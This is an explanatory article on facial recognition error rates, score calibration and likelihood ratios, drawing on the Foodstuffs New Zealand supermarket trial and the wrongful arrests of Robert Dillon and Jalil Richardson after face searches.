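Image quality mainly affects the scores between two pictures of the same person. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best algorithm for police portraits in NIST's tests missed a correct match about once in 500 attempts. The same algorithm missed about one in 30 when it matched pictures from a kiosk camera to visa photographs.

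The camera can also determine which group has the highest miss rate. Grother and colleagues found that Black and White people had the lowest miss rates in American police portraits. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, misses were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The police portraits, unlike the border pictures, came from a standard set-up designed to work well for all races. NIST mentions under-exposure of dark skin, over-exposure of fair skin, and cameras that aren't adjusted for very tall or short people. A buyer can correct all of these problems without changing the software.

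Few large collections of bad CCTV images come with known identities, so for *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated 50,000 artificial faces and used a second program to label them by race and sex. For each run, they drew a database of 167 faces, with a racial mix close to that of the United States, and searched it with another 167 images, 83 of people in the database and 84 of people outside it. They degraded the search images by changing the contrast, brightness, blur, pose or resolution, and repeated the whole procedure 256 times.

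Misses became more common as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly became less common, and were most common when the images were close to their original quality. This is probably because a clear picture produces high scores for lookalikes as well as for the right person, while heavy blur lowers both. However, low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many false positives. According to one sentence in the paper's discussion, both kinds of error increase with degradation, but this contradicts the paper's results for false positives.

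Black people, and Black women in particular, tended to have the highest false positive rates. As the images got worse, the gap in false positives between groups narrowed but the gap in misses widened, with Asian and Black women generally missed most often.

A match from a blurred picture is usually no more likely to be correct than one from a clear picture, because blur reduces correct matches as well as false ones. Suppose blur halves the FPIR of the Cognitec software at 0.80, from 2.7 to 1.35 per cent, and cuts its TPIR from 99 to 30 per cent. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the PPV then falls from 80 to 71 per cent.

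The result also depends on keeping the threshold fixed. An investigator who lowers it because a search with a blurred picture finds no match will bring back the false matches. Cuellar and colleagues are still right to warn that investigators are least likely to question a match when the picture is good.

The experiment was limited to one open-source matcher and a database tens of thousands of times smaller than a national one. It changed one feature of the image at a time, whereas a CCTV still may be dark, blurred and taken from above all at once. When the person being searched for was in the database, the search image was an altered copy of their database picture, so the experiment did not test the effects of ageing or a change of hair. The artificial faces may also be less varied than real ones.

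The stored images also stayed clear throughout. In a shop, the watchlist pictures may be poor. The Federation of American Scientists says the software can match two bad images of different people because they are bad in the same way. The Federation describes this as a probable cause of the many false matches at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters.

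### The Foodstuffs trial in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, faced all these uncertainties when it ran live face recognition in 25 shops from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The system looked for people on the shops' watchlists. New Zealand's privacy regulator monitored the trial and published its findings in June 2025.

The software came from Vix Vizion, an Australian company. *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's summary of its findings, says that the technology lacks training data for New Zealand's population. The regulator therefore couldn't be "completely confident" that bias had been dealt with, including any effect on Māori and Pacific people. Tests on Black, White and Asian people in Britain or America don't settle whether the software is biased in New Zealand, because the size and even the direction of gaps in error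 rates vary between groups and algorithms.

The cameras made 225,972,004 scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. That is a PPV of 69 per cent if every unconfirmed alert was wrong.

A low base rate could explain why New Zealand's PPV was lower than the 99.5 per cent London's police had, even if the software worked equally well in both places. The counts give no reason to blame the software or its unfamiliarity with New Zealanders. New Zealand had 534 unconfirmed alerts, or one for every 423,000 scans, while London had one false alert for every 300,000 faces. The rates of correct alerts differed far more, with one for every 187,000 scans in New Zealand and one for about every 1,450 faces in London.

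The comparison is rough because the New Zealand total includes repeated scans of the same person. That total averages about 42,000 scans per shop per day, far more than the likely number of customers. If each visit produced ten scans, there was one unconfirmed alert for every 42,000 visits.

Two trained employees were supposed to check each alert before anyone acted on it. The Rotorua Daily Post reports that staff still approached nine people who weren't the person on the watchlist and asked two of them to leave. The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error. That explains why the checks failed, but each case began with a false match by the software.

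Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90 to 92.5 per cent after two misidentifications that harmed shoppers, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. On an unfamiliar scale, a 2.5-point increase could have a large effect or a trivial one. To find out which, the company would need to count the correct and incorrect alerts that had scored between 90 and 92.5.

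The number of mistakes is uncertain. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical article based on the full inquiry report, Sagen counts up to 13 cases in which the checks failed and 104 more in which the shops' notes were unclear. Sagen fairly calls all 117 potential failures, but then treats them as evidence of a much worse accuracy problem. Unclear notes can't establish that, though they do mean nobody can be confident the total was only nine. Sagen also quotes the regulator's criticism that Foodstuffs should have checked the watchlists for low-quality images before the trial began. Poor watchlist images contributed to one of the serious misidentifications.

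Staff wrongly ordered a woman out of a Rotorua supermarket, and in December 2024 she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, arguing that the facial recognition technology was discriminatory. Before the regulator published its findings, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reported that Foodstuffs had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the technology was racially discriminatory.

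The trial's totals don't show whether the false-alert rate differed between groups. Suppose all 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, and one group made up a fifth of the shoppers. If that group's false-alert rate were five times everyone else's, it would have received about 297 of those alerts. If the rates were equal, it would have received about 107, and the trial's totals would be the same.

A local test of a different product shows that such evidence can be obtained. BixeLab, a testing laboratory, examined the software that New Zealanders use to prove their identity online with a selfie. Biometric Update's *BixeLab report shows NZ selfie biometric system accurate for all* reports no significant bias, but slightly higher false positive rates for Māori and Pasifika people. Those rates can't be assumed to apply to the supermarkets, which used different software, cameras and watchlists.

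The Office of the Privacy Commissioner found that the supermarket trial of facial recognition complied with the Privacy Act and had reduced serious violent incidents. Because a risk of bias remained, it made human checks a condition of using the technology. It also expects businesses to monitor how skin tone affects the accuracy of identification (*Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*).

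## Turning a score into a probability

Calibration replaces a similarity score with an estimate of the chance that two images show the same person. Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021), in *FairCal*, define it for a system that gives each pair of images a number *C* between 0 and 1. The system is calibrated if

$$P(\text{same person} \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value *c* that it reports. Of all the pairs that get 0.7, for instance, 70 per cent must be genuine, meaning that they show the same person. The probability on the left always refers to some population of pairs, so a system can be calibrated for one population and badly wrong for another.

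### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

The developer runs the software on pairs of images with known identities, then fits a rule that turns any score into a probability.

The simplest rule is a table of score bands, like the one for the Cognitec results. But that table turns a score of 0.849 into 36 per cent and 0.851 into 96 per cent, so developers usually prefer a smoother rule.

Platt scaling, or logistic calibration, fits an S-shaped curve:

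$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Here *s* is the score, and the computer calculates the *a* and *b* that make the known answers most probable. The curve becomes a straight line if we plot the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Estimating only two numbers takes little data, but the log odds may not follow a straight line. For example, from one Cognitec band to the next, starting at 0.70, they rise by about 1.1, then 2.6, then 3.7.

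Beta calibration allows such a bend, for scores between 0 and 1:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c$$

When *a* and *b* equal 1 and *c* equals 0, beta calibration returns the score unchanged. It can therefore preserve a score that is already a calibrated probability, whereas Platt scaling would distort it.

Isotonic regression uses no fixed formula and assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose ten labelled pairs, from the lowest score to the highest, are different, different, same, different, different, same, same, different, same, same. The algorithm starts by giving each "same" pair a 1 and each "different" pair a 0. Wherever the numbers fall, it averages neighbouring values until none do. The third, fourth and fifth pairs end up with one third each, and the next three with two thirds. The top two pairs keep their 1, so the method assigns them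 a probability of 100% based on only two examples.

### Checking the result

Checking calibration requires labelled pairs that the developer did not use for fitting. A reliability diagram groups these pairs by predicted probability and plots the share in each group that are genuine. For a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of genuine pairs, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.10 to 800 pairs, of which 12 per cent are genuine, and 0.90 to 200 pairs, of which 85 per cent are genuine. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.026.

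A low ECE doesn't make a system useful. If half the pairs are genuine, a program that ignores the photographs and always answers 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Testers therefore also use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each prediction and the truth, counted as 1 for a genuine pair and 0 otherwise. A perfect program scores 0, while the one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell people apart, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration.

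### The base rate inside a calibrated number

Suppose a vendor calibrates its software on a set in which half the pairs show the same person, and a new pair scores 0.93. The odds that its two images show the same person are then 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13. Before scoring, the odds for a pair from this set were 1, so the score multiplied them by about 13. This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, and it means that a score of 0.93 is about 13 times as probable when the images show the same person as when they show different people.

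A user with a different base rate should keep the 13 and replace the rest. van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, give the formula for voices, and it works equally well for faces:

$$P(\text{same person} \mid s) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi)}$$

where *r* is the likelihood ratio and π is the prior, the probability before anyone looks at the score. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the result is 0.0133 / (0.0133 + 0.999), or 1.3 per cent.

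This is less surprising when expressed as counts. Among a million pairs with that base rate, 1,000 are genuine. If 13.3 per cent of the genuine pairs and 1 per cent of the others get this score, that gives 133 genuine pairs and 9,990 false ones.

If the calibration set had some other base rate *b*₀, the user has to take that out first:

$$r = \frac{c}{1-c} \div \frac{b_0}{1-b_0}$$

Salvador and colleagues used two public test sets with different base rates: half the pairs in Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) are genuine, compared with a quarter in Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). A calibrated 0.93 from BFW corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 40. At a prior of 1 in 1,000, that gives a probability of 3.8 per cent, compared with 1.3 per cent for a calibrated 0.93 from RFW. Two vendors could therefore both report 0.93, and both be perfectly calibrated on their own data, even though their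 evidence differs greatly in strength. A calibrated probability is of little use to a buyer without the base rate of the set used to calibrate it.

The correction also changes how the Cognitec bands look. A score between 0.85 and 0.90 occurred in 5.5 per cent of mated searches and about 0.2 per cent of non-mated ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 27. At a base rate of 1 per cent, only about 21 per cent of these matches would be right, compared with 96 per cent in the laboratory's test. For scores between 0.80 and 0.85 the ratio is 1.6 / 2.5, or 0.64. Such a score makes it *less* likely that the software has found the right person than the base rate alone would suggest, although a threshold of 0.80 reports it as a match. (These ratios hold only for a database of 180,000 images.)

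The base rate matters even in the band from 0.90 up, which had no errors. The band's true false positive rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300, which would make the ratio about 1,200. With one mated search in 1,000, a match in this band would then be right only slightly more than half the time.

### When the scores themselves change

The correction replaces π but not *r*, so it works only if *r* is the same in the new population. But *r* depends on how often genuine and non-genuine pairs get a particular score, and a population shift can change either frequency.

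Suppose strangers' scores and same-person scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages six standard deviations apart. A score four standard deviations above the strangers' average then has a likelihood ratio of about 400, which at a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a 29 per cent probability of a match. If the system is used on a new population in which strangers score half a standard deviation higher, the same score has a ratio of about 62 and the probability falls to 6 per cent. If instead blurred images lower the same-person average by one standard deviation and strangers' scores don't change, the ratio rises to about 1,800 and the probability to 64 per cent. A user who corrected for the base rate but kept the original likelihood ratio would report 29 per cent in all three cases.

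The only remedy is to measure the scores again on labelled images from the new setting. Such images can be hard to get, so developers have been tempted to generate them.

### Thresholds set on artificial faces

The European Union's new Entry/Exit System checks travellers' faces at the EU's borders. The rules set error targets for the central system but don't specify how member states should choose their own thresholds, and privacy law restricts the use of real travellers' photographs. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, July 2026) tested whether computer-generated faces could be used to set these thresholds instead.

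This is a narrower kind of calibration, which sets one threshold for a chosen false match rate (FMR) instead of giving every score a probability. Apila used a small recognition model called EdgeFace and two artificial collections, FLUXSyn-ID with 14,889 invented people and Syn-Multi-PIE with 10,000. For each collection, and for the two combined, Apila found the threshold that 0.1 per cent of different-person pairs scored above, then repeated this for stricter targets down to 0.001 per cent. Apila then tested the thresholds on two sets of real photographs, Color FERET, which has controlled portraits of 994 people, and CFPW, which has everyday pictures of 500. The table shows some of the results for the 0.1 per cent target.

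| Threshold set on | Threshold | Tested on | Actual FMR | Genuine pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | Color FERET | 0.0007% | 0.0% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | Color FERET | 0.0002% | 0.3% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.640 | CFPW | under 0.0002% | 28.5% |
| Both combined | 0.567 | CFPW | under 0.0002% | 14.2% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.492 | Syn-Multi-PIE | 2.39% | 0.1% |

Apila concludes that the FLUXSyn-ID thresholds transferred reasonably well to the controlled portraits. That is fair for border control, because hardly anyone was wrongly rejected. But the actual FMR was about 140 times lower than the target, so the thresholds were badly calibrated even for these portraits. They rejected few genuine pairs only because such pairs score very high in Color FERET. With the everyday pictures in CFPW, the same kind of miscalibration led the Syn-Multi-PIE threshold to reject 68 per cent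 of genuine pairs at the strictest target.

This probably happened because the invented people look too much alike. Different-person pairs had an average score of 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in Syn-Multi-PIE, compared with 0.015 in both real sets. The resulting thresholds were all too strict on real faces, but a transferred threshold can also be dangerously lenient. The one in the last row of the table produced 24 times as many false matches as intended.

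Apila tested only one model, and neither of the real datasets came from a border. Still, the advice to use artificial faces for development and real, representative ones to set the final threshold seems sound. A threshold for a very low FMR depends on the few most similar pairs of strangers, which are the hardest for an image generator to get right.

### Likelihood ratios in forensic science

Forensic scientists often stop at the likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the court. According to the *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, face comparison is moving away from statements such as "it is a match" towards likelihood ratios, which the European network of forensic institutes strongly recommends. Most examiners still compare faces by eye, and *From understanding to justifying* notes that they often express the result in words. But software can also supply a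 number, by the same route as calibration:

$$LR = \frac{f(s \mid \text{same person})}{f(s \mid \text{different people})}$$

The scientist plots one curve of scores for many same-person pairs and another for many different-person pairs, then divides the height of the first curve by the height of the second at the score in question.

A system that reports calibrated likelihood ratios (LRs) is ten times as likely to report a ratio of 10 for a same-person pair as for a different-person pair. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer summarize this property as "the LR of the LR is the LR". The ratios for different-person pairs must therefore average 1, which a laboratory can test by running its system on many pairs known to show different people. If the average is much higher than 1, the laboratory is overstating its evidence, though a few huge values can dominate the average.

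### Does a similarity score ignore how common a face is?

A calibrated likelihood ratio can still mislead in a particular case. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, explain why with blood types. A match between a suspect's blood type and that of blood at a crime scene is much stronger evidence if the type is AB negative, which under 1 per cent of people have, than if it is O positive, which about 40 per cent have. The likelihood ratios should be about 100 for AB negative and 2.5 for O positive. But if the laboratory records only a similarity score, "same type", and two random people share a type 28 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1 / 0.28, or about 3.6, for either type.

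The same problem arises with faces, because a man whose face resembles many others is more likely to score high against a stranger's photograph. A likelihood ratio calculated from face pairs in general doesn't account for this, so it can overstate the evidence against him when he is innocent.

Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, measured the error in a simulated population, where the true ratio is known. Each of 1,000 simulated sources has a single measurable feature instead of a face. The sources' averages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and repeated measurements of one source vary around its average with a standard deviation of about 1.

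In this example, a suspect's measurements average 2, and the measurement from the crime scene could be either 0 or 4. Both differ from the suspect's average by 2, but 0 is common in this population and 4 is rare. The true likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.3 for a measurement of 0, which is evidence against the suspect being the source, and about 1.5 for a measurement of 4, which is evidence for it. A method that uses only the size of the difference has to give both measurements the same ratio, about 0.5 here.

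Morrison drew 100 sets of training data from the population and compared each method's ratios with the true ones. The errors are in base-10 logarithms, and the last column converts them to factors.

| Method | Median error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation from the measurements | 0.050 | 1.12 |
| Score for difference only | 0.192 | 1.56 |
| Score for similarity only | 0.204 | 1.60 |
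| Similarity and typicality, smoothed curves | 0.088 | 1.22 |
| Similarity and typicality, logistic calibration | 0.124 | 1.33 |
| Similarity and typicality, bell curves of equal width | 0.281 | 1.91 |
| Similarity and typicality, bell curves of different widths | 0.552 | 3.56 |

A score that includes typicality (how common the features are) can roughly halve the error. But the methods in the last two rows did worse than ignoring typicality, because bell curves fitted these scores badly. When the curves had different widths, the ratio began to fall as the score rose. So the choice of conversion mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Morrison and Enzinger (2018) used further simulations to argue that pure similarity scores aren't appropriate for forensic ratios at all. One simulated feature can't show how large the error is for faces, whose templates contain hundreds of numbers.

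Neumann and Ausdemore reject every score-based ratio proposed up to 2019 as a measure of the weight of evidence. In their simulations, ratios built from pairs of images of people in general tended to overstate the evidence. They also object that such ratios address whether two images come from the same unknown person, when the court wants to know whether this suspect is the person in this image. Using the suspect's own images to build the ratio addresses the court's question but can produce contradictions. With two suspects, A and B, the same evidence can favour B if the calculation starts from A, and A if it starts from B. They accept that scores may still be useful for making decisions with known error rates.

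Vergeer (2026) defends the use of scores in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*. The paper compares the main types of system using strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which reward a forecaster most for giving the true probability. Vergeer agrees that ratios calculated directly from the features of a known suspect perform best and simple score-based ratios worst. But the best type is also the hardest to build, and even the worst does better on average than the prior odds alone. Vergeer therefore argues that it makes no sense to ban a weaker system where no stronger one exists.

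I think Vergeer is right about the average, but the critics are also right about individual cases. In the blood example, 3.6 is the correct ratio for someone who knows only that the types match, and a court that used it in every case would do better than one that ignored blood. But that ratio would overstate the evidence against every O positive suspect, and a laboratory that knows the type has no good reason to ignore it. Vergeer's result also assumes that all the systems are well calibrated, which is hard to achieve when casework images differ from the calibration set.

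### Calibrating different faces differently

A single calibration curve gives the same probability to every pair with a given score, although that score may be weaker evidence of a match for some groups. Because the curve doesn't change the order of the pairs, it also preserves the differences in false positive rates between groups. Salvador and colleagues therefore require a system to be calibrated within each group, so that 0.9 means a 90 per cent probability of a match in every group.

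Their method, FairCal, doesn't require data on anyone's ethnicity. It sorts the templates into 100 clusters of similar faces and fits a separate beta calibration in each. If the two images fall into different clusters, it takes a weighted average of the two results. In one example, a common threshold gave Black people 15 times as many false matches as White people, and FairCal cut this to 1.2 times. With one version of an older recogniser, FaceNet, the average calibration error across ethnic groups in RFW fell from 6.4 to 1.4 percentage points. With the stronger ArcFace on BFW, the error barely changed, from 2.6 to 2.5. The researchers warned that a substantially different dataset would most likely need new calibration.

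*Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, June 2026) replaces the clusters with a continuous correction. The method uses the similarity score and the midpoint between the two templates, which indicates what sort of face the pair has. One version, AC-Linear, feeds both into a logistic formula. Another, AC-Density, starts from Platt scaling and adds a correction that also depends on how densely templates are packed around the midpoint. This partly meets forensic critics' demand that scores account for typicality, although Brown and Russell don't present it that way.

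They tested the method with three main recognisers on RFW, BFW and a third set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). For the worst-served group, AC-Linear had an average Brier score of 0.067, compared with 0.073 for FairCal. But these are the results for all groups together on RFW, with the ArcFace R100 recogniser:

| Method | Calibration error (ECE) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FairCal | 0.017 | 0.053 |
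| AC-Linear | 0.022 | 0.051 |
| AC-Density | 0.039 | 0.048 |

The new method has better Brier scores but worse calibration errors, and the other two recognisers show the same pattern on RFW. Its Brier scores are better there because it tells people apart better. Someone who needs accurate probabilities might reasonably prefer the older method.

The method also needs enough examples from every group. When Brown and Russell kept only 5 per cent of the African pairs in the RFW calibration data, AC-Linear's Brier score for that group worsened from 0.066 to 0.077, while plain Platt scaling stayed at about 0.075. A third version, built on a neural network with 527,361 parameters, did worst on LFW, which has only 6,000 pairs. With the AdaFace recogniser and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it found 47 per cent of genuine pairs, compared with 89 per cent for the uncorrected score.

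How the system prepares images can matter more than any later correction. On LFW, an older set of ArcFace templates gave 81.7 per cent accuracy, which AC-Linear raised to 84.7. New templates made from properly aligned faces gave 98.8 per cent, and AC-Linear did not improve on that. In the main tests, the calibration and test pairs came from the same dataset, and Brown and Russell acknowledge that a learned correction may not transfer to a new population or a new way of capturing images.

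### Why equal calibration and equal error rates conflict

Even perfect calibration within each group can't make a system fair in every sense. If two groups have different base rates and the scores are imperfect, a system calibrated in both groups can't also have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate in both. Salvador and colleagues cite this result from earlier work by Alexandra Chouldechova, Jon Kleinberg and others.

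Suppose a system gives each pair of faces a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, and counts 0.9 as a match. It compares 1,000 pairs from each of two groups. Half the pairs in group A and 18 per cent of those in group B are genuine. The system is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs given 0.9 | 500 (450 genuine) | 100 (90 genuine) |
| Pairs given 0.1 | 500 (50 genuine) | 900 (90 genuine) |
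| Non-genuine pairs wrongly matched | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |
| Genuine pairs missed | 50 of 500 (10%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

A match is right 90 per cent of the time in either group, but the system misses half the genuine pairs in group B and only a tenth in group A. If the developer gives group B the same two error rates as group A, 10 per cent each, the system will match 162 of group B's 180 genuine pairs and 82 of its 820 other pairs. Only 66 per cent of group B's matches will then be right, so a label of 0.9 would overstate the probability that a match is correct.

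Better engineering can shrink the conflict by reducing errors, but can't remove it unless the errors fall to zero. The conflict may not show up in a benchmark that has the same share of genuine pairs in every group. It can still appear when the system goes into use, if one group is on the watchlist more often than another.

Brown and Russell point out that calibration in each group doesn't guarantee an equal PPV either. If most of one group's matches score just above the threshold and most of another's score far above it, the first group's matches will be wrong more often, even though every individual probability is correct.

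Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up. Salvador and colleagues keep calibration and equal false positive rates but let miss rates differ, because a false match in policing can lead to an innocent person's arrest. They note that unequal miss rates also matter when face matching controls an office door, because employees in groups with higher miss rates would be locked out more often.

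## Using a match as evidence about a person

Even a well-calibrated score does not reflect where the candidate lives or where they were at the time. An investigator has to weigh the match together with such evidence, and can use likelihood ratios to do so.

### Multiplying the evidence

The calculation starts with the prior odds that the candidate is the person in the probe image, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence:

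$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid \text{same})}{P(E_1 \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid \text{same}, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{different}, E_1)}$$

Here *E*₁ is the match, *E*₂ is something learned later, and "same" means that the candidate is the person in the image. The second ratio has to take *E*₁ into account unless the two pieces of evidence are independent given the person's identity. This means that if an investigator already knew whether the candidate was the right person, learning about the match would not change how probable they thought *E*₂ was.

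Suppose a restaurant camera films a suspect known to staff as a regular customer. Police search a statewide database with software that performs as Cognitec's did in the laboratory, and the best candidate scores 0.87. Scores in that band had a likelihood ratio of about 27. If there was an even chance that the suspect was in the database, the prior odds are 1 and the match raises them to about 27, a probability of 96 per cent.

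The officers then learn that the candidate lives 300 miles away. Suppose one regular customer in 200 lives that far from the restaurant, compared with half the people in the database. The address is a hundred times less probable if the candidate is the right man than if he is a lookalike. The final odds that he is the right man are 1 × 27 × 1/100 = 0.27, a probability of 21 per cent.

Counting the matches gives the same answer. For every 100 wrong matches in this band, there would be 2,700 right ones. About 50 of the 100 wrongly matched people would live that far away, compared with about 14 of the 2,700 correctly matched people.

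If the candidate lived in the town, the same score would be close to conclusive. Nine in ten regular customers live there, compared with only one in a hundred people in the database, so the address would multiply the odds that the match is correct by 90 instead of dividing them by 100.

The staff could be wrong that the suspect was a regular customer. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that he was only visiting, and that one visitor in 20 comes from 300 miles away. The address is then 36 times less probable for the right man than for a lookalike, instead of 100 times, and the final probability that the match is correct is 43 per cent. That is still far too low for an arrest on a 96 per cent match.

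### The prosecutor's fallacy

William Thompson and Edward Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). The fallacy is mistaking the probability of the evidence if the suspect is innocent for the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence.

At a threshold of 0.85, the Cognitec software returned a stranger in about 1 in 500 searches for people who were not in the database. If only 1 per cent of searches are for people who are in the database, 10,000 searches produce about 97 right matches and 20 wrong ones, so about 1 in 6 matches is wrong. In that case, a prosecutor who told a jury that a match had only a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong would be mistaken.

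Thompson and Schumann also described a defence lawyer's fallacy. If one man in 100,000 would match, a city with a million men contains about ten innocent men who match, and the lawyer argues that the evidence is therefore worthless. But the match greatly narrows the possible suspects, from a million to about eleven, though this is nowhere near enough to convict one of them.

A "93 per cent match" invites a cruder mistake than either, because the 93 isn't a probability at all.

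### Why a line-up after a search adds little

Police often follow a search by showing a witness the candidate's photograph among several others. If the witness picks the candidate, that identification isn't independent of the match, because the software selected the candidate for looking like the person in the probe image. A witness who remembers that person may well pick the candidate even if he is innocent.

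Suppose a witness picks the culprit from six photographs 60 per cent of the time. If a fingerprint or a tip led police to an innocent suspect, the witness might pick him 10 per cent of the time, so a pick would have a likelihood ratio of 6. An innocent suspect found by a face search looks like the culprit, so the witness might pick him 50 per cent of the time, which would reduce the ratio to 1.2. In the restaurant example, a ratio of 6 would raise the probability from 21 to 62 per cent, while a ratio of 1.2 would raise it to 24 per cent.

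The other photographs in a lineup can make a mistaken identification more likely. Police usually choose these "fillers" to resemble the suspect, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a Florida case. But a suspect found by face matching was selected because he resembles the culprit, so fillers chosen to resemble him tend to look less like the culprit than he does. Choosing fillers who resemble the person in the footage would reduce the problem.

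The lawyers add that in more than half of 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. This point is weaker than it seems, because police are less likely to make an arrest when the witness rejects the candidate, so those cases seldom appear in a list of wrongful arrests.

A witness can still add evidence by remembering something the probe image doesn't show, such as a tattoo or the person's voice or height.

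### The arrest of Robert Dillon

In the Florida case, Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, is suing the city of Jacksonville Beach, two officers and the Sheriff of Jacksonville over his arrest in August 2024. His complaint, filed on 13 July 2026, contains both quotations from police records and allegations that the defendants can still contest.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a Jacksonville Beach McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next morning, an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance video. The man's face was in low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police used these photographs for the search, although the police had access to the video itself.

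The lead investigator, Officer Scott O'Connell, sent the images to other agencies. Sergeant James Walters of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied on 15 December, and O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photographs had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers allege that Walters didn't warn O'Connell that the result was only a lead, or tell him how many other candidates the search had returned or their scores.

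Dillon's lawyers asked on 30 November 2026 to amend the complaint again. According to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026), they now say that a patrol officer ran the search and pasted the software's output, "Similarity: 93%", into an email that called it a match. Walters forwarded the email, and by the time the similarity score reached O'Connell's notes, it had become a "93% match". The same words later appeared in the warrant application.

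The new filing also alleges that three days after the match, a crime analyst at the sheriff's office put the image through several face recognition programs "with negative results", and that nobody told the Jacksonville Beach police. The weight of this result depends on whether Dillon's photograph was in the databases those programs searched. If it was, and if the programs would have found him in 70 per cent of such searches had he been the person in the image, the negative result should have cut the odds that he was that person to less than a third of their previous value.

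O'Connell called Dillon on the day he received the match. Dillon says he told O'Connell that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. He says O'Connell replied, "I'm convinced it's you." The lawyers allege that O'Connell left this call out of the case file.

In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. The manager wrote that she was 100 per cent sure the man was number two, who was Dillon. She had been on duty that night but was busy and didn't hear everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photographs. According to Torpey's account of the new filing, the girl had described a man she believed to be in his sixties, while the five fillers were roughly 44 to 54.

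The same manager had told O'Connell that the suspect was a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times before. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, so this was the same kind of evidence as in the restaurant example. O'Connell had also asked for number-plate records, and cameras across the county had not recorded either of Dillon's two vehicles over three days. This is weaker evidence than his lawyers suggest, because if such cameras catch half the cars that visit, finding nothing only halves the odds that he had visited, and a visitor might come in someone else's car.

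The lawyers allege that the warrant application left out the plate search, the distance, the "regular customer" remark, the phone call and the poor quality of the image. It did state that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". A judge reading that would naturally count the search and the line-up as two separate identifications.

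The judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped all charges on 24 October.

The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that all warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. Jacksonville Sheriff T.K. Waters said that if an officer came to him with a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The city opposes the latest amendment, and the court had not ruled on it by 2 December 2026.

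### Jalil Richardson and the two eyewitnesses

The same sheriff's office cites its witnesses to defend its part in a second wrongful arrest. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville reported unknowingly buying a stolen car from a stranger in a supermarket car park. An officer ran surveillance footage through face-matching software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife told reporters that officers had called him an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

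The buyer picked Richardson from a photo line-up, and so did the buyer's brother at a separate showing. One judge signed a warrant, and a second found probable cause after a full hearing, where the buyer identified Richardson again. The sheriff's office stresses this in Action News Jax's *JSO*. Richardson spent about 83 days in jails in the two states. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026 after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away.

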